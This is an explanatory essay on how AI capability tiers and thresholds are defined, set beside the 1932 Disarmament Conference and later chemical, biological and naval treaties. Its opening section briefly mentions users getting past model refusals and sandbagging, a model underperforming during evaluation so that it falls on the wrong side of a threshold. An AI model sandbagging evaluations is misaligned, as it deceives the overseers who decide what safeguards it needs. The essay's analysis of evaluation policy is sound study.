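# Defining tiers of dangerous AI capability, with and without numerical thresholds

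## What a capability tier is and the jobs a number can do in it

A capability tier is a level of dangerous ability in an AI system at which stricter duties begin for whoever builds or releases it. AI companies use tiers to decide when a model needs stronger protection against theft or misuse. Legislators use them to decide which developers must test and report, and some proposals would use them to limit what anyone may build. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried to sort weapons in a similar way, by their offensive character, effectiveness and danger to civilians. Like those delegates, drafters of AI tiers must decide what counts as dangerous and where the dangerous part begins. Some define this in words and others in numbers, which may refer to arithmetic operations, test scores, deaths or dollars.

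### Basic terms

Capability means what an AI system can do when a competent person prompts, equips and tests it, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. Propensity means what a system tends to do unasked. Most locksmiths, for example, have the capability to open a neighbour's front door but no propensity to do it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes the same distinction between behaviour under ideal conditions and behaviour in real deployment, with everyday prompts and safety mechanisms in place.

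The distinction matters in practice because developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can still get past the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue (Karnofsky, 2024, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*). A refusal is evidence about propensity. If a company based its tiers on refusals, it would classify a model as harmless until somebody found a phrasing that got past them.

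Uplift is the improvement in a person's or group's success at a harmful task compared with what they could do without the system. In an everyday analogy, a novice cook makes a soufflé with an experienced baker on the phone, and the uplift is how much better it turns out than the one the cook would have made from a recipe book. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study as a comparison of people who have an AI model with a baseline, such as people who have only the internet. A model that repeats what any search engine returns therefore gives little or no uplift.

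A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capability from causing harm. A pharmacist's locked cabinet, for example, restricts access to drugs without making them weaker. The usual safeguards for AI are limiting access, monitoring use and protecting the model from theft.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its time. Applying even this term means putting a number on "near". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. They concede that a specialised system could be dangerous in one field but score poorly on general tests, and so fall outside their definition.

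### The four parts of a tier

Driving licences are a familiar example of tiers. In much of Europe, an ordinary car licence covers vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes, and heavier vehicles require a further licence. The rule has four parts: a property (the vehicle's weight), a line (3.5 tonnes), a test that shows which side of the line a vehicle is on (its registration papers or a weighbridge), and a consequence of crossing the line (another driving exam). A capability tier needs the same four parts, although drafters often combine two of them or leave one out.

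Karnofsky's "if-then commitments" illustrate the parts of a capability tier. A company promises to have risk mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or development if it doesn't. One of his candidates for X, which he calls tripwires, is the ability to guide a "nonexpert" through making and using a chemical or biological weapon that would be "catastrophically damaging". The property is skill at giving such advice, and the words "nonexpert" and "catastrophically damaging" specify where the line is. The test he proposes is whether the model can walk an amateur all the way through a safe task of the same difficulty. The consequence is that the company must leave consumers no easy way to get such help from the model.

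None of those four parts contains a figure, so a tier can be written without one. Karnofsky used figures to choose his tripwires but did not include them in the wording. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. Anyone who ran his test would also have to decide how many amateurs must succeed before the model counts as having crossed the tripwire.

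The test is the part of a tier's definition most likely to fail to match the others. When Karnofsky wrote, the companies' published evaluations were fairly easy, such as whether a model could answer questions about chemical and biological weapons. A model that fails an easy test is far from the line on almost any reading of it, but a pass is weak evidence of danger, because answering questions is much easier than coaching an amateur through making such a weapon. He therefore wants each tripwire to come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. Success in a controlled setting would still not prove real danger outside it, so he argues that once a model does well on the hardest practicable test, a company should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability and act accordingly. A model may also perform below its true capability during an evaluation,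 which Bengio and colleagues call sandbagging, and so be placed on the wrong side of even a clearly defined line.

The safeguards required at a tier can need a threshold of their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews the safety policies of twelve companies against a standard that pairs two indicators, one for the level of risk and one for the strength of the safeguards. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching one, and a company that cannot manage that should pause. A rule that only requires a company to "secure the model" lacks the second threshold, so a reader cannot tell how much security would satisfy it.

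### Four jobs for a number

A number can define the category outright, as the voting age does. A citizen who turns eighteen may vote, and no official assesses the citizen's judgement. The closest example in AI law is the figure of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as a multiplication, and the figure is the total for all of a model's training. Some writers confuse this total with a rate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, gives the unit as operations per second, which measures how fast a computer works.

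It is debatable whether the 10^25 figure defines a tier. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, write that the Act classifies general-purpose models above the figure as posing systemic risk, which sounds like a definition. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the Act "presumes" that they do. The second reading fits better with the Act's own account of systemic risk, quoted by Bengio and colleagues, which refers to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On that reading, the Act defines the category in words and uses the number to presume which models belong to it.

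That makes the figure almost a proxy, a different job in which a measurable quantity stands in for the property that matters. US Executive Order 14110 is a plainer example. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to notify the government before development and to report their security measures and safety test results. The order used compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Koessler and colleagues stress that compute is therefore a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before there is a model to test. Koessler and colleagues would use it as a first filter, but never to decide whether a risky release may go ahead.

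When a proxy no longer tracks a category as closely as it did, the category's definition stays the same, but the proxy sorts models less accurately. Brundage and colleagues give the example of pre-training compute, the amount of computation used in the first and once dominant stage of training. Early rules used it to decide which models they covered. Developers have since relied more on later stages of training and on extra computation while the finished model runs.

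Numbers can also be evidence that a system meets a criterion stated in words. Suppose thirty amateurs attempt a harmless laboratory task as hard as making a weapon, fifteen with the model's help and fifteen with a search engine. Nine of the first group finish, compared with two of the second. Success rates of 60% and 13% are good evidence that the model can advise a nonexpert, but they don't establish whether 60% is enough, or whether 30% would have been. If the company then writes into its policy that the tier begins at 50%, that number becomes part of the tier's definition. This happens easily, and often without anyone remarking on it, because a tester who must report yes or no needs some cutoff.

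The last job of a number is to set how large a harm must be for the rule to cover it. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), legislation in California and New York covers risks that materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Such a figure doesn't measure anything about the AI system. Choosing it is a value judgement, so two legislators could agree on exactly what a model can do and still disagree about whether the threshold should be 50 or 500 people.

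### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

Writers on AI policy use the word "threshold" for three different lines. A capability threshold is the line, in words or numbers, at which a system enters a tier because of what it can do. A compute threshold is a line at a stated number of operations used in training. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm taken together, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. For attacks that people carry out with an AI system's help, Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm in a year as

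E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success.

An invented example shows how risk, capability and compute thresholds can treat the same model differently. Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of computer break-in 1,000 times a year, with a 2% chance of success and $500,000 of damage from each success. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If the open release of a new model raises the chance of success to 5%, the expected harm rises to $25 million, so the model adds $15 million. Suppose that offering the model only to vetted customers would cut that added harm to a fifth, or $3 million. A risk threshold of $5 million in added harm would forbid the open release and allow the restricted one. A capability threshold would give the same result for both releases, because the model's abilities are the same.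 A compute threshold would classify the model by the computing power used to train it, before anyone attempted a break-in.

Real policies differ in the same way. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyberattack thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found that OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect from it, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing DeepMind's. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its lines risk thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues reclassify them as capability thresholds because they mention neither likelihood nor severity.

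Other industries have long used true risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For deaths, regulators seldom rely only on probability multiplied by severity, because that treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people as equal to the certain death of one. They more often set a maximum frequency for each of several accident sizes, with lower limits for larger accidents.

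For AI, Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the most principled of the three kinds of threshold but the least usable, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk would be too much, then work out how a model might cause harm, and then set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would pass that limit. Companies would rely mainly on the capability threshold for decisions. A tier defined in plain words can therefore rest on a calculation that its readers never see. Koessler and colleagues found that, in practice, companies had mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and had paid less attention to how likely that harm was.

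### Fixing the property and the line in words

Drafters could try to fix the property and the line in words alone, but the obvious loss is precision. Karnofsky objects to phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave a great deal to whoever designs the test. Stelling and colleagues found company thresholds that rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition behind them. They asked for measurable conditions, which could be quantitative or qualitative, so a threshold without numbers need not be vague. For example, "walks an amateur through the whole task" contains no number but is specific enough to be useful to an outside tester.

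Anterola and colleagues would still convert company wording into numerical floors, so that outsiders can compare companies and check them. They produced a working calculation for cyberattacks, using inputs they present as their own illustrative estimates, but judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any figure. In such cases a criterion in words has the advantage, because a company can adopt it before the data exist and need not rewrite it each time training methods change. A single rule can also combine the two approaches. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for industry-wide limits would make the first threshold depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one of the common yardsticks.

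## The 1932 conference that tried to sort weapons by character

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, under the League of Nations, and adjourned for good in June 1934 without a treaty. Its delegates argued over two ways to disarm. Quantitative disarmament reduces totals, such as the number of soldiers, naval tonnage or military spending. Qualitative disarmament bans only certain kinds of weapon, but bans them entirely. For example, a country might keep two-thirds of its tanks under a quantitative treaty, but none, or only those of a permitted kind, under a qualitative one.

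The conference started from a largely quantitative draft convention written by a Preparatory Commission. The version in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932) has blank columns for each country's troops, with letters in place of country names. To fill in the blanks, governments had to agree how strong each of them should be compared with its neighbours. Banning a kind of weapon seemed to avoid that quarrel, because every country would follow the same rule.

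### What each power stood to gain or lose

The same rule would affect some countries more than others. Hugh Gibson, the American delegate, argued in February 1932 that almost every nation had promised not to wage aggressive war, so the conference should abolish the weapons used mainly for it. According to *Disarmament Discussions 1932-1934*, an American government account, he wanted special restrictions on tanks and heavy mobile guns, and an end to submarines, lethal gas and germ warfare. The United States was mainly a naval power with a small army, and none of these proposals would have abolished the battleship.

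Britain also depended on its navy. It wanted to abolish the submarine, but it considered light tanks essential to its small volunteer army and used aircraft to police its overseas territories.

Germany had the most to gain from a general ban on the weapons that the Treaty of Versailles (1919) already restricted for it, because the ban would make it other countries' equal without rearmament. In April 1932 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning offered to keep the existing limits on Germany's "offensive" weapons if all other countries accepted them. He also wanted to double the army to 200,000 men. Davies (2004) points out in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* that France would have lost all its heavy weapons while the German army doubled.

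Germany had invaded France twice since 1870, and no sea separated the two countries. In 1919 Britain and the United States had promised to help France against another German attack, but the US Senate refused to ratify the treaty and Britain then withdrew. French governments therefore wanted guarantees of security before they gave up weapons. They proposed an international police force and international control of civil aviation.

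### Three tests joined by "or"

The General Commission, the conference's main negotiating committee, adopted two resolutions on 22 April 1932. The League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932), by the committee on chemical and bacteriological weapons, reproduces both. In the first, the Commission approved "the principle of qualitative disarmament", which it defined as "the selection of certain classes or descriptions of weapons" whose possession or use a general convention would either prohibit absolutely to all states or internationalise. In the second, it told specialist commissions to examine land, sea and air armaments and pick out any that were

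- "the most specifically offensive" in character,
- or among those "most efficacious against national defence",
- or among those "most threatening to civilians".

The delegates joined the tests with "or", so a weapon that met any one of them qualified. The second test concerns only how well a weapon works against a country's defences, so an anti-aircraft gun would not meet it even if it hit every bomber it fired at.

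The delegates had supplied two of the four parts of a tier, the property (in three versions) and the consequence (a ban or international control). They had not supplied the line, because "most" ranks weapons without showing how far down the ranking the ban should reach. The specialist commissions had to find that point and a way to test for it.

### Warships

Before the Naval Commission could classify any ship, its members disagreed about whether a weapon has an offensive character. Some delegations argued that whether any naval weapon is offensive or defensive depends on whether the aggressor or the victim uses it. Others thought the resolution concerned sudden attacks on a country's territory, and wanted to know which weapons would help the attacker more than the defender.

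The Commission concluded that it was "very difficult, if not impossible, from a purely technical point of view" to separate mainly offensive ships from mainly defensive ones. It replaced the first two tests by asking which weapons would be most likely to bring rapid success to a state that adopted a policy of aggression or undertook offensive operations. The delegations still could not agree on an answer, so the report in the League of Nations volume sets out their separate statements.

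| Weapon | Met none of the tests, according to | Met at least one test, according to | Depended on size, according to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Australia, Britain, Japan, United States | China, Italy | 17 delegations, including France, Germany and the Soviet Union |
| Aircraft carriers | United States; France, if they carried no bombers | Germany, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and others | |
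| Submarines | Finland, France, Japan, Latvia, Poland, Romania, Venezuela | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Soviet Union, United States | Denmark, Greece, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Turkey, Yugoslavia |

Britain, the United States, Japan and Australia called the battleship the backbone of defence for countries with long coasts or vital sea routes. Italy said it too had long coasts and vital sea routes, and that its life depended on its fleet, but concluded that battleships met all three tests. The seventeen delegations in the last column agreed that battleships became offensive above a certain tonnage and gun calibre (the width of the barrel). Germany, Spain, Romania and the Soviet Union all proposed 10,000 tons, but Germany put the calibre at 11 inches, Spain and Romania at 8, and the Soviet Union at 12. France wanted to allow whatever tonnage a ship needed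 to survive modern attack, and gave no figure.

Britain argued that an aircraft carrier was only a floating aerodrome, so any danger came from the aircraft. Fifteen delegations replied that a moving aerodrome brings new targets within range, and that most reconnaissance aircraft could drop bombs.

The most elaborate argument was about the submarine. Under the laws of war, a warship that stopped a merchant vessel had to see to the safety of the people on board. Britain, Argentina and Australia pointed out that a submarine has no room for them, and too few sailors to take the captured vessel into port. It is also weak on the surface, so its captain will always be tempted to sink ships without warning, as captains had done in the First World War. France and eight other delegations blamed the wartime sinkings on the orders captains received, which governments could change. They called the submarine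 "the best defence of small or medium navies". China and Italy considered submarines defensive as long as battleships existed, but offensive if battleships disappeared.

### Guns and tanks

The Land Commission made more progress when it replaced the word "offensive" with a definite task, breaking open a fort. Its experts worked out that an attacker needed a gun of about 250 mm calibre firing a 200 kg shell against about one metre of concrete, and a gun of more than 320 mm firing a shell of over 500 kg against about two metres. A 155 mm shell penetrated only 45 cm. Calibre was a proxy, but it was based on measurements. The Commission unanimously accepted a text that named guns in these two classes as the mobile artillery most threatening to national defence.

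The delegations disagreed about guns below 250 mm, which made up most of those in use. One group considered guns threatening above about 100 mm, another above 155 mm and a third above 220 mm, while others thought that guns in this range strengthened defence more than they weakened it. Germany read "about 100 mm" as including its 77 mm guns and everything larger.

The experts judged a gun's danger to civilians by its range, because a gun that can reach far beyond the enemy's troops is more likely to be used on towns. They disagreed about how deep a battlefield was. Some delegations counted only troops near the front and objected to guns of over 105 mm that could fire effectively beyond 15 km. Others included reserves that could arrive by lorry from 50 km away, so they objected only to guns with a correspondingly longer range.

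The Commission split into three camps over tanks. Many delegations held that every tank met the tests, because tanks make surprise attacks much easier. A second large group used weight as a measure of power and objected only to tanks above roughly 20 to 25 tons. France answered that only a tank of at least 70 tons could assault a modern fort. France also argued that the heaviest tanks might be the most defensive, since an army could use them as mobile fortresses to close a gap in its line.

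Light tanks raised a further difficulty, because many countries had tractors and other vehicles they could convert. The experts estimated that under favourable conditions a country could begin producing improvised tanks in quantity within three weeks. Some delegations therefore thought a ban on light tanks would be useless, while Poland asked for controls on tractor factories if the conference restricted tanks.

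The delegations disagreed even about fortresses. Germany argued that a fortress near a frontier could shelter an invading army and shell the neighbouring country. Belgium answered that an invader needs a field army and gets almost nothing from a fortress, which cannot move. Italy considered frontier forts defensive if both neighbours had similar ones and offensive if only one did.

### Aircraft

The Air Commission agreed that bombing was a grave threat to civilians, but it could not define the bomber as a kind of aircraft because, in several important countries, "exactly the same aeroplanes form part of bombing and scouting units". The Commission looked for a measurable quantity instead. The danger from an aircraft depended on the load it could carry and its ability to reach the target. Load varied too much to measure directly, so the Commission turned to unladen weight, the weight of the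 aircraft without crew, fuel or military equipment.

Eighteen delegations thought unladen weight alone was sufficient. Twenty-one wanted to add horsepower and wing area, because a more powerful engine would let an aircraft of the same weight carry more. The eighteen replied that builders could easily change both, and that nobody had a satisfactory definition of horsepower.

Belgium, Mexico, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland examined a large number of aircraft then in service and found two limits. Almost every aeroplane above 1,500 to 1,600 kg unladen met all three tests, although Switzerland preferred a limit of 1,200 kg. No aeroplane met them if it had at most 600 kg of weight, 200 horsepower and 25 square metres of wing. They could find no simple rule between these limits to separate aeroplanes that met the tests from those that did not.

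France proposed to attach duties to a middle band of this sort. National air forces could keep aircraft below a lower limit, restricted only in number, and would have to give up aircraft above an upper limit. They could keep aircraft between the two limits only if they promised them to the League for action against an aggressor. France left the figures for both limits to be decided later.

None of these weights worked well for the third test. Even small quantities of incendiary bombs could do great damage to a town, so the Commission found that any aircraft that had the range and could carry something besides its pilot could be effective against a town. Germany wanted to count all military aviation as meeting the three tests, but lost the vote 22 to 7.

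### Why poison gas was easier

The committee on chemical and bacteriological weapons had fourteen members, including all the great powers, and finished in two weeks. It agreed unanimously that chemical weapons met the third test, because nobody can control gas after releasing it and it may drift to civilians far away. Some members doubted that gas was specifically offensive, but the committee saw no point in discussing this, since meeting one test was enough. It wanted bacteriological weapons included even if they met none of the tests, because they revolted "the conscience of humanity".

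The committee also refused to grade gases by how harmful they were. According to its report in the League of Nations series, a list of permitted gases would need constant revision, and soldiers under attack might mistake a permitted gas for a forbidden one. Its ban therefore covered the use of any harmful substance to injure an enemy, including substances not yet discovered. Disinfectants stayed legal, and so did explosives, unless they were designed to give off poison. Lawyers now call a rule based on purpose a general-purpose criterion, and later treaties relied on it.

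Such a rule needs no figure for tonnage or calibre, which made agreement easier. States also had less to lose by accepting it. The committee dealt mainly with the use of gas in war, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited for the states that had ratified it, and left enforcement aside. The Soviet delegation complained that this did little more than repeat the Protocol and did nothing about peacetime preparations for chemical warfare. No delegation in that committee claimed that its country's safety depended on gas, as several had claimed for the battleship or the submarine.

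### From the Hoover plan to the British draft

On 22 June 1932, President Herbert Hoover tried to end the technical arguments by proposing to reduce the world's arms by nearly one-third through bans and numerical cuts. The plan would ban tanks, chemical warfare, large mobile guns and bombers. It would cut the number and tonnage of battleships by a third, and the tonnage of aircraft carriers, cruisers and destroyers by a quarter. Submarine tonnage would also fall by a third, and no country could keep more than 40 submarines, more than 35,000 tons of them in total, or any submarine above 1,200 tons. The plan did not ban submarines, even though the American delegation had told the Naval Commission a few weeks earlier that they met all three tests.

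Hoover divided each country's army into the troops it needed to keep order and those it needed for defence. He based the first number on the peace treaties, which allowed Germany 100,000 soldiers for about 65 million people, and proposed cutting the rest by a third. A country of 39 million with an army of 360,000 could count 60,000 as police and would lose 100,000 of the remaining 300,000. If its army had only 90,000 men, it would lose 10,000. Countries with large armies, such as France, would therefore have to make the largest cuts.

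Britain replied on 7 July with different limits. It refused to cut the number of its battleships, because it might need them in several parts of the world at once, but offered to make new ones smaller. Their maximum size would fall from 35,000 to 22,000 tons, and their guns from 16 inches to 11, if other countries also accepted smaller cruisers. Britain calculated that this would eventually remove 195,000 tons of battleships, compared with about 175,000 under Hoover's plan. It also wanted submarines abolished or, failing that, limited to 250 tons each.

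On 23 July the General Commission adopted a resolution recording what had been agreed so far. The resolution prohibited chemical, bacteriological and incendiary warfare on the committee's terms, but left the figures for guns and tanks to the future convention. Germany then walked out because the conference had not recognised its equal rights. It returned after Britain, France and the United States accepted that principle in December, on condition that all nations also had security.

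In March 1933 the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, presented a complete draft convention with the figures filled in. Davies says it allowed armies of 200,000 men to all countries except Russia, and limited mobile guns to four inches and tanks to sixteen tons. The naval limits came from the London treaty of 1930.

| Proposal | Mobile guns | Tanks | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, June 1932 | None above about 100 mm or with a range above 15 km | None | No military aircraft |
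| Hoover, June 1932 | No "large" guns | None | No bombers or bombing |
| Britain, July 1932 | None above 155 mm | None above 20 tons | No bombing except within agreed limits; a limit on aircraft weight |
| General Commission, July 1932 | A limit, without a figure | A limit, without a figure | No bombing, if states could agree how to enforce the ban |
| British draft, March 1933 | None above 4 inches (about 102 mm) | None above 16 tons | No bombing except for "policing" |

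The draft would also have replaced the Versailles limits on Germany and given it equality in land forces within five years. France asked for a four-year trial of the inspection system first, and Britain agreed in September. Adolf Hitler, who had become chancellor in January, took Germany out of the conference and the League on 14 October 1933.

### Bad criteria or unwilling states

Historians have mostly argued about which government was to blame. According to Davies, older British writers such as A. C. Temperley and John Wheeler-Bennett held that France wrecked one chance after another. The French historian Maurice Vaïsse defended his country's caution as a reasonable response to German rearmament. Dick Richardson and Carolyn Kitching put much more of the blame on Britain, which refused any new security commitment in Europe and insisted on keeping bombers for colonial policing. Davies himself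 argues that France conceded more than any other great power.

Some of these charges go too far. Philip Noel-Baker, who assisted the conference's president, said Britain's reply of July 1932 flatly rejected almost everything Hoover had proposed. But in that reply Britain accepted the ban on chemical warfare and broadly agreed with Hoover about large guns and aircraft carriers, though it resisted him on tanks, bombing and battleships.

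There is good evidence that governments did not much want a treaty. Davies cites a French planner who privately called the core of his government's first proposal "unreal" except as a tactic, and British officials who considered the 1933 draft a demonstration for the public at home. The technical answers also often matched national interests. The Soviet delegation complained that the land experts were "only expressing the ideas and wishes of their respective delegations". By November 1933 the steering committee blamed political questions for the deadlock, according to a letter from the conference's president, Arthur Henderson, in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume III* (1936).

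Self-interest does not explain all the disagreement. Britain and the United States both wanted to abolish submarines, so neither had a motive to make them look harmless, yet they applied the same words and came to opposite answers. The American delegation found the submarine the naval weapon best suited to a surprise attack, while the British thought it could not break down a country's defences quickly and met only the civilian test. The experts did much better with a narrower criterion, such as whether a gun could break through a metre of concrete.

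Numerical limits did not produce a treaty either. Anyone could check a four-inch gun or a sixteen-ton tank against the British draft, but negotiations still collapsed over when Germany should have equal rights and what security France would get in return. Hitler was in power by then, so the draft's failure doesn't show whether numerical limits could have worked a year earlier. Governments' unwillingness to agree still explains the lack of a treaty better than the loose wording of the first two tests does. That wording explains the smaller failure of the commissions in spring 1932, because almost any delegation could use it to classify its own weapons as defensive.

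## How later arms treaties combined categories and numbers

Few treaties after 1932 classified weapons by whether they were offensive. Some banned weapons by their purpose. Others listed restricted items or defined weapons by measurements such as weight, gun calibre or range, as the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had already done. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty classified equipment partly by how a country had tested it.

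### Bans by purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention also bans making and keeping them. It took effect in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). Article I covers germs and toxins of "types and in quantities" that lack a peaceful justification, but it gives no figure. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but no vaccine programme needs tonnes of it. A fixed limit in grams would achieve little, because a small culture of bacteria can grow into a large one within days.

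The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly ran a weapons programme for about two decades. Its Biopreparat organisation employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites to work on anthrax, smallpox and plague. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Better wording would not have helped, because smallpox prepared for use in war clearly had no peaceful purpose. The convention provided no inspectors to enter laboratories and check the type, quantity or purpose of what they held.

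The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similar rule, the general-purpose criterion. Article II counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The convention therefore allows a waterworks to keep chlorine but bans an army from putting it in shells.

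This wording prevents the kind of loophole left by an older, narrower rule. Before the First World War, governments had banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically legal because soldiers released the gas from canisters.

The purpose rule has its own weakness, because governments can disagree about the purpose. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a drug related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage-taking, and more than 120 hostages died. The dispute over whether the law enforcement exception covered such drugs lasted until December 2021, when the treaty's members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that it did not cover their use as aerosols.

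The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is simpler. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power. Lamberth and Scharre argue that this meant the drafters didn't have to predict how lasers would develop, and they judge the ban successful so far. A limit in watts would have had to separate the banned weapons from military rangefinders, some of which can also damage eyes.

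### Lists with quantities attached

An inspector cannot use a purpose test to decide which of the world's chemical plants to visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has three lists, or schedules, of chemicals that its members must monitor and report. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so an unlisted poison is still illegal if somebody intends to use it as a weapon.

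The criteria for placing a chemical in a schedule are qualitative and set no minimum toxicity. For Schedule 1, states consider whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon, whether its structure and toxicity make it suitable for use as one, and whether it has "little or no use" for other purposes. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may make in large quantities.

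The treaty then uses numbers to decide how much attention a site receives. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* gives the Schedule 1 limit as one tonne per country at any time. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare it. In the table below, the Schedule 2 figures come from the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The Schedule 3 reporting figure comes from the text in Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and the inspection figures in the last two rows come from *Thresholds*, by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

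| Chemicals | Example | A site must report above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, starred | BZ, an incapacitating agent also used in making medicines | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | PFIB, a by-product of making non-stick plastics | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and ink | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
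| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A company that crosses one of these thresholds must fill in forms or admit inspectors. Crossing one does not itself break the treaty, and a company could break it with a few grams while staying below them all.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not change from 1997 until 2020, although Western governments knew by the 1990s about the Soviet nerve agents called Novichoks. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), these governments kept the agents out of the negotiations because a public list would have revealed their intelligence sources and drawn attention to a new class of poison. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England.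 That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1, and Russia responded with its own proposal.

The two sides disagreed about how broadly to describe a chemical. In the families that the three countries proposed, each molecule has four places where the attached group can vary. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, counts 879 carbon chains of up to ten atoms, leaving out rings. Two of the places can hold any of these or a hydrogen atom, so they have 880 options each. The other two sit on the same nitrogen atom, where swapping them makes no difference, so they have 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 combinations. The total is

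880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10^11 molecules.

Russia objected that some of these might not be very toxic. Its own version of the same two families allowed chains of only one or two carbon atoms and covered seven molecules.

The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the three-country proposal in January 2019. Russia objected within the 90 days the treaty allows, so the matter went to the annual conference of all members. Russia then dropped one group of chemicals that the OPCW's staff considered unsuitable for Schedule 1. The conference adopted both proposals in November, under the amendment procedure cited in OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and the change took effect on 7 June 2020.

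In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was still not on the list. The OPCW found that it combined structural features of two of the new entries. It seems to belong to a family that the amendment had left out and that Costanzi and Koblentz had urged states to add four months earlier. Molecules in that family have the same kind of core as those in one of the new entries and the same kind of side branch as the molecule in the other. The poisoning was still illegal under the general-purpose criterion, so the gap in the list affected only the duties to declare and inspect.

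### Numbers that define the weapon

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 used tonnage and gun size to classify warships. The text held by the National Library of New Zealand defines a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun larger than 8 inches. The treaty limited the total tonnage of replacement capital ships to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, according to the official British text from the FCDO (1924). No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

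The treaty set no limit on the number of smaller warships. Most earlier cruisers were well below 10,000 tons, but all five navies now built them at or near that weight, with 8-inch guns. Designers gave many of the early ones thin armour to save weight. Italy and Japan also built cruisers well above 10,000 tons and declared them as 10,000. The treaty had no inspectors, and it is hard to tell by looking at a ship from shore whether it is a thousand tons too heavy.

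The London treaty of 1930 limited total cruiser tonnage and divided cruisers into two classes by whether their guns exceeded 6.1 inches, but it did not limit the number of guns. Japan had no room left in the heavier class, so it built the *Mogami* class, whose ships each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns. The United States and Britain responded with large cruisers carrying fifteen and twelve 6-inch guns, respectively. After the treaties expired, Japan replaced the guns on each *Mogami*-class ship with ten 8-inch ones, which made the ships heavy cruisers by the treaty's definition.

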